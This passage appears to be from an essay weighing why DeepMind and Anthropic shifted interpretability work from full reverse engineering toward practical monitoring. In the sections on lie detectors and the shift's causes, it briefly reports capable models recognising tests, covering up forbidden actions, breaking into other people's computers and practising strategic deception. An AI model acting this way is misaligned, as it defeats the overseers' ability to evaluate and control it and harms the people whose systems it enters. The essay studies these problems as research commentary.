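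Sparse autoencoders also introduce errors, which Nanda and his colleagues say show no sign of going away. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model usually made it predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Tracing circuits would require autoencoders in several layers, which could make the predictions worse still. Bushnaq thought few people outside the field realised this, because papers usually reported the error in a way that made it look small.

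Gao basically agreed with Bushnaq but still suggested a way to measure progress. Gao proposed converting the error into lost training computation, as Bushnaq had, and also measuring how well people can explain when each feature becomes active. A good explanation would cover all the cases in which the feature is active and no others. The field would be making progress if it improved one measure without worsening the other.

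The DeepMind researchers don't think such measures are enough. They ask what a lower error means if it isn't zero, and how low it must be for the method to be useful. They want people to judge reverse engineering as they would any other approach, by whether it helps with practical tasks.

If understanding improves steadily but becomes useful only near the end, this standard would make good research look worthless for years. But Gao's measures could show steady progress even if that understanding never becomes useful. This is the main disagreement between the two sides, and the results so far don't settle it.

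Another objection is that a full explanation of a model with a billion concepts and millions of circuits would be too long for anyone to read, and a shorter one would have to leave things out. Amodei's answer was to automate the work. By 2025 Anthropic was already using AI to label features and was trying to automate the search for circuits. Automation could produce the full explanation, but people would still depend on AI to read it and tell them what mattered.

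The best reason to continue is still the one Olah gave in 2021, that people can test only for the problems they think of. A proxy task has the same limitation. Nanda and his colleagues themselves warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a benchmark by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" but still miss strategic deception.

They would reply that discovering the unexpected doesn't require full understanding. Sparse autoencoders have already done it despite their errors, for example by revealing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or place. This reply is strong if the aim is to find more problems, but weaker if the aim is to show that no serious problem remains. Nanda now considers that second aim too narrow a basis for the whole field.

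The disagreement is partly about how many people should do each kind of work. Nanda and his colleagues don't want ambitious reverse engineering to stop, and they call it "one bet among several". They claim that an additional researcher would probably do more good on practical problems. Someone could accept that and still want a hundred people working on full understanding.

The balance could also change if the work gets easier. If Cammarata is right that most neurons are readable, researchers could skip much of the effort of finding features. The Information reported that Sam Altman was interested in that work, which suggests that some wealthy people take the possibility seriously. But as testingthewaters points out, the leading companies keep their models' designs secret, so nobody outside those companies knows whether Goodfire's techniques would work on them.

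### Failure, useful tools or less time?

DeepMind's change is partly an admission of failure. Its researchers tried to find a complete, readable description of what a model represents and concluded that they were still far from one. They leave open whether more time and investment would have helped.

This is harder to say of Anthropic. Lindsey first cites what models now do and how hard they are becoming to monitor, reasons that would apply even if reverse engineering had been going well. Sina adds that researchers gradually came to see full reverse engineering of a large model as extremely difficult and perhaps impossible in the near term, though it doesn't quote them saying so. The two explanations are compatible, since a team is more likely to leave a slow project for urgent work if the project is also disappointing.

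The old programme produced useful tools, though some of the most useful owe little to reverse engineering. Even the simple tools need someone who can work with activations and recognise a misleading result. Nanda and his colleagues say that interpretability researchers were the best people for the Sonnet 4.5 work, even though it wasn't mechanistic interpretability. If so, the years of studying circuits benefited Anthropic in a way its founders had not described, by giving it people who could do this kind of work when it became urgent.

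Shorter timelines could have made the turn to monitoring and investigations more urgent, but they wouldn't by themselves explain it. The DeepMind team gives extra weight to work that would be useful if AGI, which it uses to mean very advanced AI, came in two to five years. But it says it would want quick feedback even if AGI were 20 years away, because it thinks research with feedback progresses faster. Anthropic already thought in 2023 that human-level AI might come within a decade, and it pursued the long-term agenda anyway.

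A simpler explanation, which fits both companies better, is that researchers could now directly study the behaviour they wanted to prevent. In 2021 no capable models recognised tests, covered up forbidden actions or broke into other people's computers, but by 2025 some did. Nanda said that the Sonnet 4.5 work would have been impossible a year earlier. Anthropic also had incidents of its own that it needed to explain.

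If that is the main reason, Anthropic will probably return to some of its long-term work once monitoring improves or it has enough people for both. If the team has lost faith in full understanding, it will leave that work to others even when it has people to spare. The number of researchers it assigns to circuits over the next few years will be better evidence of its reasons than what it wrote in December 2026.
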